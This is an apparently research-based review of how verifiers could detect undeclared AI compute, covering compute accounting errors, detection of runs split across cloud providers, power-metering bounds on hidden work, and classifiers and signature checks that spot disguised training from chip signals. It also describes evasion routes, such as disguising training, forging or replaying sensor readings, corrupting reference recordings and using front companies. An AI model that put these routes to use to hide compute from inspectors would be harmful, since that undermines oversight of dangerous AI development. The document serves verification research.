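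Data from more months may help, but averaging reduces only errors that are independent from month to month, and not a constant bias such as a wrong assumption about utilisation. A real error would probably have a random part and a constant part, which combine as they do in the nuclear inspectors' D statistic. With a random part of 2.6% and a constant part of 1.5%, the error in one month is again 3%. The chance of detecting a steady 5% diversion then grows as follows:

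| Months of data | All error independent | Mixed error | All error constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| 6 | 99% | 86% | 51% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 51% |

With the mixed error, the verifier cannot reliably detect a diversion smaller than 4.9%, however many years of data it collects. Measuring the site's true utilisation more accurately would reduce the constant part of the error, which would help more than collecting data for longer.

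These figures assume that the verifier runs one test, on the average of all the months. If the verifier also ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest site would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The verifier would have to raise the threshold for each test to keep the overall rate at 5%.

A constant bias cancels out if the verifier compares a site with its own past. Bonner and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors look for trends in a series of balances as well as for single large differences. If an operator is honest for six months and then diverts 5% for the next six, comparing the two halves of the year would reveal the change about 95% of the time, given the mixed error above. The comparison would not reveal a 5% diversion that had been constant since monitoring began, and an honest operator's records might show a similar change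 after it installed new software or took on a different kind of customer.

### What a balanced total hides

A site's chip-hours can add up even if the operator has lied about the work. Suppose the legal limit for a training run is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP that actually used 1.5 × 10²⁵. On 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation, the run takes about 43 days, or 10.4 million chip-hours. If the operator lists all of those hours but says that utilisation was only 27%, the balance shows no gap between recorded use and capacity.

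A verifier who was confident that such a run should reach 40% would object, because at that rate the declared work would account for only 6.9 million of the 10.4 million chip-hours. But 27% is within the range of real workloads, and the operator could blame inexperienced engineers or an unusual model design. The verifier would have to examine the run itself to settle the matter.

A verifier can also learn little from totals about the kind of work done. Two sites could each report 6.57 million chip-hours, with one answering chatbot queries and the other training a new model. AI chips can also run scientific simulations, and a false label would not change the total. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the declared use is plausible. If a major AI company said it had spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, a verifier would have reason to look further.

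A total also doesn't show who was behind a job. The customer in the billing records may be a front for someone else. Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing a customer's computing with its declared business, so that unusually heavy use by a biology laboratory, for example, would raise questions. They concede that a sophisticated buyer could set up or acquire a company whose business would justify the use.

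### Splitting work between providers

If the law limits how much computing each customer may use, a customer can exceed the limit by dividing a job among several cloud companies. Someone who bought 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP from each of three companies would exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP by a fifth, but each company would see only 40% of the permitted amount. All three companies could have accurate usage records that balance against their capacity.

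Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could catch most compute structuring. The term comes from finance, where structuring means breaking up a large transaction to avoid reporting rules. A developer might partly train a model with one company and then move it to another, or split the run across several companies at once, with the parts exchanging updates. It might also disguise the training, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that it looks like a chatbot service.

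Their proposed method works as follows:

1. The cloud company checks each job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its servers. If any of these exceeds a set threshold, the job counts as possible training.
2. For each customer, the system adds up possible training jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up those that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
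4. If either sum, or the two together, reaches the legal limit, the customer is due for inspection. The same applies if the jobs ran fast enough to train a leading model within three or four years.

The limit in their example is 10²⁶ FLOP, which comes from a 2023 US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025. They suggest flagging individual jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, so that a developer could not avoid notice by splitting a run into a few large pieces.

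Seferis and Fist say that cloud companies already collect most of the necessary data. They argue that disguising a training job can only add activity to it, because the job still needs the same computation and data traffic. The main exception they see is training in which the separate parts exchange almost no data. Experiments in 2023 and 2024 cut communication about 500-fold, but with models of at most a billion parameters, on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist expect that training a leading model would still produce noticeable traffic even after a 1,000-fold reduction. They acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a large model independently and combine them at the end.

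They have not tested the method on real jobs, and note that public datasets of cloud workloads do not resemble the training of leading models. They also give no false-alarm rate. A single high reading is enough to flag a job as possible training, so the first step could flag many ordinary jobs that the later steps would have to clear.

A bigger weakness is that the method examines one customer's jobs at a time. If a developer bought computing through three front companies, it would appear as three smaller customers unless someone had linked them. Seferis and Fist rely on identity checks to link such companies, and on cloud companies reporting large jobs to one another or to a central body. Only some of this reporting exists, and extending it to the United States, the European Union and China would require an agreement among them. Avellar and Grunewald also want cloud companies to share data,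 citing banks, which already exchange information about suspected fraud.

The method would also miss the 5% diversion at the example site. The diversion amounts to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a quarter of the rate needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four years. Seferis and Fist would probably accept that, since they aim to catch the training of leading models. But a company that diverted its own chips could leave the job out of its records, and the method would then have no usage from that job to count.

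### Totals as a first screen

Some people who work on verification think compute totals are too coarse to be worth much. A total can help enforce a cap on the size of training runs, but it is almost useless for checking whether a company tested a model before releasing it, left out forbidden training data or used the model for a banned purpose. The share of compute used for training rather than inference is hardly more informative. To check such rules, the verifier needs evidence about individual jobs, ideally in a record the operator cannot alter afterwards.

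Total chip-hours are easy to collect and reveal relatively little. Operators already count chip-hours because the industry usually bills by them. A total also doesn't reveal the model or the code, both of which a verifier might need to re-run a job. Provisioning audits are more intrusive than a single figure for the whole site because they link computing to particular customers. Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as "relatively invasive".

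Totals are most useful for deciding where to look more closely. Suppose a verifier checks the totals at 20 honest sites every month, with σ at 3% and a 5% false-alarm rate. It would raise one false alarm a month on average, and could investigate that site without examining jobs at the other 19. If one site began to divert 5%, the monthly test would flag it after about two months on average, provided the errors were independent from month to month. If the errors were constant, the site might pass every time, so the verifier should also choose some sites at random for closer inspection.

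The acceptable gap between recorded use and capacity will shrink as AI developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. After two years at that rate, diverting 5% of a site's compute would produce as much capability as 45% of it does today. Baker and colleagues therefore expect methods with large errors to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, when a small undeclared share can do little harm.

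## Metering electricity to bound hidden computation

Usage records come from the operator, who can alter them. Electricity use is harder to fake, because every operation takes some energy and a verifier can fit its own meter to the cable that feeds the chips. The verifier can estimate the number of operations by dividing the month's electricity use by the energy per operation, then compare the result with the number the declared work needed. The estimate is imprecise because the energy per operation varies widely, and the operator controls most of the things that change it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much computation an operator could hide within this variation, using measurements of the Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100.

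### Why one energy total fits many amounts of work

A chip's power draw has a part that depends on how much it computes and a part that does not:

power = energy per operation × operation rate + overhead, or P = r × F + P₀.

P is in watts and F is in operations per second. The energy per operation, r, is on the order of a picojoule (pJ), a trillionth of a joule. The overhead, P₀, is the power the chip draws when idle, for example through electrical leakage and cooling.

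Suppose a chip draws 300 W on average, of which 100 W is overhead. The other 200 W can power 100 trillion operations a second if each takes 2 pJ, or 200 trillion if each takes 1 pJ. The meter reads the same in both cases, so neither a single reading nor a month's total distinguishes them.

Four things mainly determine the energy per operation. The most important is the number format, or how many bits the chip uses for each number. A 32-bit format (fp32) takes far more energy than a 16-bit one (fp16) or 8-bit whole numbers (int8). The values also matter, because transistors use energy when they switch, and multiplying zeros switches few of them. Fetching data from distant memory takes more energy than reusing data already on the chip. The energy also rises with the square of the supply voltage. Clock speed matters indirectly, because chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster. It has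 no direct effect because a faster clock raises the switching power and the operation rate in proportion.

Kimpson and colleagues measured the first three on an A100:

| What varies | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 |
| Values in the calculation | 1.88 |
| Where the data sits | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (an estimate, not measured) |

A chip's power draw is known to depend on the values it processes. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with different numbers and saw power vary by up to 67%. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the 67% increase came with random values rather than fixed ones, and the chip also ran about 4% slower. Each operation therefore took roughly 74% more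 energy, including overhead.

### Spare energy and spare time

The calculation makes two assumptions that favour the verifier. The first is that the meter is accurate, since random noise averages out over a long period. The second is that the declared work really ran, which the verifier would have to confirm separately, for instance by re-running part of it. The operator controls everything else and wants to add hidden work without using more electricity in total than an honest site could have.

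Let D be the number of declared operations and T the length of the period in seconds. The verifier knows only that each declared operation took between r_low and r_high, and that the overhead was between P₀,low and P₀,high. An honest operator could have used as much as

r_high × D + P₀,high × T,

so the verifier can raise an alarm only above that figure. A cheating operator does the declared work as cheaply as possible and keeps the overhead low. The difference is energy it can spend on hidden work:

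spare energy = (r_high − r_low) × D + ΔP₀ × T,

where ΔP₀ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead. If each hidden operation takes at least r_hidden, dividing the spare energy by r_hidden gives the largest number of hidden operations it can pay for.

To turn this number into a share of the machine's capacity, divide it by F_max × T, where F_max is the peak operation rate in the declared format. Let h be the share of that capacity the declared work uses, or D ÷ (F_max × T). Then

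energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ ÷ F_max] ÷ r_hidden.

The energy limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used.

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, even at peak speed, and leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, then

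time limit = γ × (1 − h).

The hidden-compute bound, β, is the smaller of the two limits. An idle machine has plenty of spare time but little spare energy, while a machine fully occupied with declared work has no spare time. Because the operator chooses h, the verifier must plan for the intermediate value where the two limits are equal and β is highest.

Neither formula contains T. Metering for a year instead of a month averages out more noise but leaves β unchanged, just as longer observation does not reduce the constant errors in compute accounting.

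### Measuring an A100

Kimpson and colleagues ran three experiments to get values for the formula. In the first, an A100 repeatedly multiplied large matrices, a task with an exactly known number of operations. They tested 60 combinations of five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of values, from all zeros to a pattern designed to flip every bit at each step. The energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for int8 zeros to 19.5 pJ for fp32 with the most demanding values. For fp16, which they took as the declared format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

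The second experiment measured the overhead in five idle states. The lowest of 25 readings was 62.9 W, from a cold chip with no software loaded, and the highest was 96.2 W, just after heavy work. Lowering the minimum and raising the maximum by 5% each to allow for measurement error gives a range of 59.8 to 101.0 W, a gap of 41.2 W.

The third experiment measured how much energy each hidden operation adds. The first experiment's figures are too high for this because they include a share of the overhead, which the chip would draw anyway. That share hardly affects r_high − r_low because it raises both values about equally. The researchers filled ten-second periods with a fixed amount of declared work and a varying amount of extra work on zeros, then measured how much the total energy rose per extra operation. At the lower end of the statistical margin, each extra operation used 0.51 pJ in int8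 and 0.76 pJ in fp16.

| Symbol | Meaning | A100 value |
|---|---|---|
| r_high, r_low | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ |
| r_hidden | Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 pJ |
| ΔP₀ | Gap between highest and lowest overhead | 41.2 W |
| F_max | Published fp16 peak | 312 trillion operations per second |
| γ | Speed of int8 relative to fp16 | 2 |

Dividing 41.2 W by 312 trillion operations per second gives 0.132 pJ per operation. The two limits meet when the declared work uses about 42% of capacity:

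energy limit = (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

time limit = 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16

So β = 1.16 in the worst case. The share can exceed one because it is measured against the machine's fp16 capacity, while the hidden work uses int8, which runs twice as fast. If the hidden work also has to use fp16, γ falls to 1, r_hidden rises to 0.76 pJ and β drops to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues think an operator secretly training a leading model would probably need a 16-bit format, so 0.66 may be more realistic in that case.

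### How much of the bound an operator could use

The formula is deliberately pessimistic in assuming that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use the least possible energy at once, and that the chip reaches its published peak rates. The researchers' own programs reached only 247 trillion operations per second in fp16, against a published peak of 312 trillion, and 308 trillion in int8, against a peak of 624 trillion. Using the achieved rates in the formula gives a β of 0.91.

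The researchers also looked for hidden work that a real chip could run, and got as much as 0.41 of an A100's capacity past the energy test while the declared work used 21.6%. The formula gives 0.72 at that level of declared work. The true worst case for a verifier who has only a meter and knows the declared format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16. Even 0.41 is far too large for a check on partial diversion.

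Baker and colleagues were more hopeful in 2025. They acknowledged that there was no simple way to work out a chip's operation rate from its power draw, but thought the relationship might be modelled with small errors for any given workload. One way was to assume that the operator wants as much useful computing as its power and cooling allow. That is usually true of an honest operator, but a cheating one can choose a way to do the declared work that uses less power.

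### Narrowing the bound

A verifier with other information can reduce β. Kimpson and colleagues add restrictions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place:

| Restriction added | β | Could a verifier rely on it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 | Only with a separate check of the work |
| The verifier knows the chip's clock speed and where the data sat | Not calculated | No |
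| The verifier re-runs declared work to measure its energy | 0.34 | No, because it also needs the clock speed |
| Hidden operations take as much energy as those in a measured language-model layer | 0.071 | No, because this is an assumption about the operator |
| The chip stays loaded and never returns to its cold idle state | 0.059 | Plausible for a busy chip, but the earlier restrictions must hold too |

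The main obstacle is knowing the chip's clock speed. The chip might report it in a signed message, the site might lock it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it from the chip's radio emissions. None of these methods is ready for use.

The verifier can re-run the declared work on its own chips to measure how much energy it takes, which removes most of the uncertainty about the values. The researchers assume that the remaining difference between the two machines is 0.05 pJ per operation. Replacing 1.09 with 0.05 in the formula cuts β to 0.34. They checked three more A100s, and the energy figures agreed to within 2–3%, but they did not compare different chip models or cooling systems. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54. If the operator can secretly change its chip's clock speed, and with it the voltage, the verifier's measurement no longer applies to that chip,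 and β stays at about 1.

The next restriction is that the hidden work must be useful. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments only multiplied zeros. To estimate the energy of useful work, the researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, in int8 on real text. They tried two configurations and used the lower result, 2.53 pJ per operation. This is five times the energy needed to multiply zeros, so the same spare energy allows a fifth as many operations, and β falls to 0.071. The researchers do not claim that all useful work takes this much energy, and an operator who found a useful computation that takes less could exceed the bound.

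Finally, a chip that is busy throughout the period cannot be in the cold idle state that gave the lowest overhead reading. Excluding the states in which the chip had no work loaded narrows the overhead gap from 41.2 to 31.3 W and brings β to 0.059. About 70% of the remaining β comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted on-site sensor that measured the overhead directly could cut β to about 0.030.

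### Can a meter detect a 5% diversion?

At the example site, the operator gives 5% of every chip's hours to undeclared work that runs at 40% of peak speed. The hidden computation is therefore

0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 of peak capacity.

That is about a third of the tightest bound, 0.059, and 1/58 of 1.16. The verifier could not rule it out from total energy use alone, however long the measurements continued.

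On an A100, hidden work at 2% of peak would average about 6 trillion operations a second. This would add about 3 W to the average power draw at the lowest measured energy per operation, or 16 W at the energy per operation of the language-model layer. Both figures are smaller than the uncertainty about the overhead, which is 41 W, or 31 W for a chip that is never cold.

Since β is a worst case over all levels of declared work, the verifier can get a slightly lower limit by using the site's own level. In the example, 85% of the hours go to declared work at 40% of peak, so h is 0.34. With every restriction in place, the energy limit at that level is about 0.046. The operator could then give nearly 12% of its hours to hidden work at 40% of peak before the total looked suspicious. If the verifier could also measure the overhead directly, the limit would fall to about 0.017, just low enough to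 exclude the diversion. But every other restriction would still have to hold, and several cannot be met today.

Larger hidden uses are also hard to exclude. The site's 10,000 chips, at their assumed peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month. If the A100 fractions applied to these chips, a β of 0.66 would leave room for 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden 16-bit work each month, which is most of the computation used to train GPT-4. With a β of 0.059, hidden work would take about 13 months to reach the GPT-4 total.

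Removal is no easier to detect this way, because the test flags totals that are too high and removing chips lowers the total. A verifier could add a lower limit, but losing the overhead of 500 chips would reduce the average by only 3 to 5 W per declared chip, which is also well within the uncertainty. If chips are substituted, the replacements may use a different amount of energy per operation, and a verifier who does not know about the swap would use the wrong range.

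### One chip, read from the inside

All of these figures come from one chip model in one computing cluster. The formula applies to other chips, but the figures may differ. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* summarises tests by Gregersen and colleagues, who repeated some of their A100 measurements on H100, V100 and RTX 6000 chips. Power on those chips also depended on the values being processed, changing by nearly 40%. Nobody has yet worked out β for those chips.

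The worst case may also be too low. The researchers were not permitted to control the clock, which stayed within 3% of one speed during the first experiment. An operator with full control could widen the range of energy per operation by lowering or raising the voltage. If r_high were 1.5 times as large, for example, the formula would give a β of about 1.45 instead of 1.16.

A real verifier would use its own meter, but the researchers read the energy from a counter built into the chip. They treated the counter as a laboratory instrument because nobody was trying to tamper with it. Its accuracy is still uncertain. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites Nvidia's documentation for an error of ±5% in power readings. Kimpson and colleagues use the same figure, but note that the documentation gives it for much older chips and that Nvidia publishes no error figure for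 the A100's energy counter.

*Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested the built-in power sensors of more than 70 Nvidia chips. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power during only 25% of the running time, and power draw could be very different during the rest. Whether the energy counter has the same gaps is undocumented. The experiments used long runs of identical calculations, for which gaps should matter less than for ordinary work.

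An external probe can measure the power draw of a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used one on an Nvidia H200, though to identify the type of work the chip was doing rather than measure how much. Doing this for thousands of chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues say that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, but that precise readings of every chip could require changes to each server. A meter further from the chips also measures the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment. The verifier has to estimate and subtract this power, which widens the overhead range and raises β. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

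There is no result yet for a whole facility, which Kimpson and colleagues leave as an open problem. An operator with thousands of chips can choose how to divide the declared work among them and which formats to use on each, and the largest amount of hidden work depends on those choices. Kimpson and colleagues also use only the total energy. Changes in power over time may help identify training, but in their model these changes add nothing to the estimate of how many operations ran.

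### Shutdown as the last resort

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory are more optimistic about monitoring declared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* examines what happens to an international agreement as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. It compares three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

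They reason that small sites look ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. A 1,000-chip site has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. By these figures, satellites would probably not find 500 chips that an operator removed from the example site and ran elsewhere.

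Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring declared chips does not become harder in the same way, because the verifier already knows where they are and can monitor each one. They would combine inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, security features on the chips, and re-runs of declared work. If these still left doubt about some chips, the operator would switch them off and the verifier would keep checking that they stayed off. The last resort is to shut down the whole facility, which is practical because cutting the power at one place turns off all the chips.

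The A100 results weaken part of this argument. If a meter leaves 5.9% of each chip's capacity unexplained, monitoring every chip separately does not remove the gap, and an operator might pool the unexplained capacity of many chips. Whether the gap matters depends on the legal limit. In the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strict limits on total computation run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP a month, the example site's 5% diversion would reach the lowest limit in less than two months and the highest in about 157 years. Lower limits therefore require more precise checks on declared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring costs to rise, but they do not estimate how small a diversion their combination of checks could find.

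Their fallback is sounder and well suited to electricity metering, because a chip without power cannot compute. If the operator has disconnected the chips, any reading above the meter's error is suspicious. The verifier does not need to know the energy per operation or estimate how much the chips have computed, which is hard to do from a meter when they are running. Leaving the chips idle but powered gives much weaker assurance. Even with no declared work, the overhead range on an A100 leaves room for hidden int8 work at up to 0.26 of capacity.

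A shutdown is costly, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that cost out of their analysis, along with legal and sovereignty disputes. Closing the example site for a month to prevent a 5% diversion would lose 7.3 million chip-hours, 20 times as many as the operator could have diverted.

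## Recognising undeclared training from chip signals

Moment-to-moment changes in a chip's power draw can show what kind of work it is doing, whereas a monthly electricity total can hide a lot of undeclared work. Training repeats a cycle of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the model's parameters, while inference has only the forward pass. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update makes training particularly easy to recognise, because power dips briefly while it runs. When thousands of chips train one model, they also pause in each cycle to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw pulses about once a second.

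Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and memory speed limits how fast it can do this.

A verifier needs to see patterns in chip signals over time because average levels can make other work look like training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested 286 configurations of non-training workloads on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training.

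### Classifiers and signature checks

One way a verifier can use these patterns is to build a classifier, a program fitted to labelled examples of training and other work. These examples are usually recorded on the verifier's own chips. The verifier then runs the classifier on signals from the operator's chips, and an alarm means that the work looks like training.

The alternative is a signature check, which needs no examples of training. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors could read the code a chip was running, to confirm that the work was permitted, and record the chip's power use at the same time. Afterwards they would monitor only the power and check that it stayed close to the recording. An alarm would mean the chip was doing something other than its declared work, though not necessarily training.

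Scher and Thiergart doubt that plain classifiers would work against a state, which could disguise its training with a modest loss of speed. A signature check should be harder to fool, because hidden work has to resemble the specific job the operator declared. But inspectors need access to the operator's chips and code while they make the recording. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could instead run the declared work on similar chips of its own. The recording would then have to match a different machine, and a backdoor in the verifier's hardware could corrupt it.

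### Nine counters on nine types of chip

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses nine counters found on every recent Nvidia chip. The counters measure power, temperature, memory use, how busy the chip and its memory are, two clock speeds, and data traffic in and out. The researchers read them once a second, which does not slow the chip or reveal the model or its data. They recorded about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining, on nine types of chip, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200.

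The classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It reduces each 30-second window of readings to 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly the power pattern repeats. On runs not used to fit it, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

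The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers fitted it to eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. A classifier fitted to a single consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

The researchers then disguised the training. Over five rounds, they alternated between devising new disguises and refitting the classifier. The classifier recognised a disguise every time once it had been fitted to examples of it. A verifier will also meet disguises it has never seen, so the researchers left each family of disguises out of the fitting in turn. The average detection rate for the omitted families was 95% when the disguises were designed without inside knowledge of the classifier, and 87% and 43% for the two families designed with that knowledge.

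Training spread over several chips was easier to find, with at least 99.6% detected. This is encouraging because training a leading model takes many chips, but the tests used single servers with at most eight. The 43% result is a reason to keep any classifier used in inspections secret. Rahman and Tajdari have published theirs and invited others to attack it, which makes sense for research.

### Who reads the sensor?

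These results assume that the counter readings are genuine. A cloud company monitoring a customer can make that assumption, but an operator that diverts its own chips could forge readings or replay old ones recorded during declared use, and a better classifier would not solve this. Rahman and Tajdari say the chip would need three protections: counters that the operator cannot alter, signed readings that it cannot replay, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version.

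Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the counters by clamping a probe, which the verifier can own, around the power cables of one H200. The probe measures the magnetic field that the current produces. It gives only one signal, but they sampled it 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Most of the useful information was below 20 kHz, and cutting the sampling rate 256-fold made little difference, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

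The researchers also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They fitted the classifier without one disguise at a time, then tested it on the disguise they had left out. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48–88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%, but the researchers added it to fix this weakness, so it may not work as well against a new disguise.

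Disguising the training also slows it by 28–69%. At the example site, a 5% diversion takes 36.5 hours from each chip every month, and the operator would get only 11 to 26 hours' worth of normal-speed training from that time.

Someone also has to install the probe inside the server and keep the operator from moving it, which Gargiulo and Kulp expect would probably require continuous monitoring on site. A power meter outside the machine can also supplement the counters. Rahman and Tajdari compared the two on a desktop computer and found that some disguised runs used much more power elsewhere in the machine, which showed up at the wall socket but not in the chip's own readings.

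### A signature check on one H200

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports what appears to be the first test of a signature check that uses signals from outside the chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 with the same kind of probe. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling, all with one small language model of 168 million parameters.

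The check works as follows:

1. A program converts each five-second window of current into 25 numbers that describe its pattern.
2. It fits a model to recordings of declared work alone, and gives each new window a score for how unusual it is.
3. A second set of declared recordings fixes the threshold, so that 5% of their windows would exceed it.
4. The monitor scores a new window every second and raises an alarm if three of five in a row exceed the threshold.

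On a separate test day, the researcher hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes in declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. He counted 47 of these as detected because an alarm was already on when they began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

In further tests with other disguises, the check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, but the highest scores for declared work overlapped slightly with the lowest scores for hidden training. The tests did not include the disguise that had most often fooled the two classifiers, or an operator that adjusted its methods to beat this check.

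Kimpson also tested classifiers on the same chip. He fitted one to that chip's declared work and to examples of training. It also found all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in less than half an hour of inference. Classifiers fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings were less reliable. One labelled all the declared prefill as training. Another mislabelled only 2.4% of it, but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. A classifier can therefore score well on its own test data and still fail on a job its examples did not cover.

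### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check depends on good recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If inspectors forget to record one of the declared jobs, the monitor will usually raise an alarm whenever that job runs. When idling was left out of the reference, for instance, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. These alarms make the monitor useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

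Some gaps in the reference cause a worse failure by raising the alarm threshold so far that hidden training falls below it. An operator could cause this failure deliberately by running training while the inspectors make their recording. In both cases the monitor raises no alarms during declared work, just as a good one would, so a lack of alarms does not show that it is working.

The verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip. In one of Kimpson's failed set-ups, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training, so a single test would have exposed the failure. But a monitor that passes this test may still miss disguised training. With another corrupted reference, Kimpson's monitor flagged over 99% of ordinary training but missed a hidden run completely. The test training needs to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would, and the verifier can only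 guess how closely that is.

Inspectors therefore have to control what the chip does during recording, and record on several days. References Kimpson made from about four minutes of a single run flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The full reference, covering several days, flagged only 0.6% of decode on the test day.

### One alarm in 8.8 hours, on 10,000 chips

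At the example site, the operator diverts 36.5 hours per chip each month, so a delay of three seconds hardly matters. False alarms matter much more. If every chip had its own monitor and raised one false alarm per 8.8 hours, the site would have

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,140 false alarms an hour,

or about 83 per chip each month. No inspectorate could investigate them all.

The true figure could be much lower or higher. Of the 8.8 hours, 8.35 were idle time, and the only alarm came during that time. The monitor ran during declared inference for only 0.475 hours and raised no alarms. After T hours with no alarms, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ T per hour, at 95% confidence. For 0.475 hours, that is 6.3 alarms an hour on each chip, or 63,000 an hour across the site. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the false alarm rate at a busy data centre.

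A longer trial could settle this. To show that the whole site would raise less than one false alarm an hour, the verifier would need about 30,000 chip-hours of declared work without any alarms. That would take a single H200 more than three years, but 10,000 chips could do it in three hours. The hard part would be making sure the chips did only declared work during the trial.

The verifier could also add up how long each chip spends in alarm over a month, rather than investigate every alarm. If the monitor recognised all the hidden work, a chip with 36.5 diverted hours would be in alarm 5% of the time. Kimpson estimated that an idle chip would be in alarm close to 0% of the time, with an upper limit of 0.1%, or about 44 minutes a month. If busy chips were similar, the verifier could ignore short alarms and still find the diversion.

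The same approach helps with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. At 3.06%, it would wrongly flag about 36,700 of the 1.2 million half-minute windows that the site produces every hour. Suppose instead that the verifier looks only at the share of windows flagged, and that the site has declared no training:

| | Share of windows flagged |
|---|---|
| Honest site | 3.1% |
| 5% diverted, 98.9% of it recognised | 7.9% |
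| 5% diverted, 43% of it recognised | 5.1% |

With so many windows, chance would barely affect these shares. But the honest rate depends on the mix of work, so the verifier has to estimate it. An error of two percentage points in that estimate would hide the diversion in the last row, no matter how many windows the verifier collected.

Lasting mismatches may be a bigger burden than brief false alarms. When an operator introduces a new model or updates its software, a signature check may flag that work until someone records a new signature. Kimpson used only one model for the declared work and did not test how the effort of recording signatures grows when a site serves many models.

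### Fewer sensors

The verifier could put probes on only some chips. If the operator did its hidden work on 500 chips full-time, 60 random probes would be enough, the same number as for a chip count. The verifier would need 139 if the monitor recognised hidden work on only 43% of those chips. But the operator could keep hidden work away from any chip with a visible probe. To prevent that, the verifier could fit identical sealed housings to every server and leave most of them empty.

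Another option is to use a single power meter for the whole site to look for the pulse of many chips training together, as in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. The disguise that was hardest to detect hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but it needed 93% more compute to train a small model equally well.

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows into a running score. For each window they calculated p, roughly the chance that an honest site would produce a pulse at least as strong. They then multiplied the score by

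1 ÷ (2√p).

A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the score by 5, while one with p = 1 halves it. If the windows are independent, raising the alarm only when the score reaches 1,000 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 0.1%. After a day, this test had found 87% of the runs with the hardest disguise. Most of the rest were too well hidden for it ever to find.

A running score would also suit monitors on individual chips. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 chips below 1%, the verifier would have to set each chip's alarm at a score of 1,000,000. Nine consecutive windows with p = 0.01 would reach that score, while five would be enough to reach 1,000. The extra delay matters little when the hidden work lasts for hours. But a chip doing only declared work could give unusual readings for a whole day, which would break the assumption that windows are independent.

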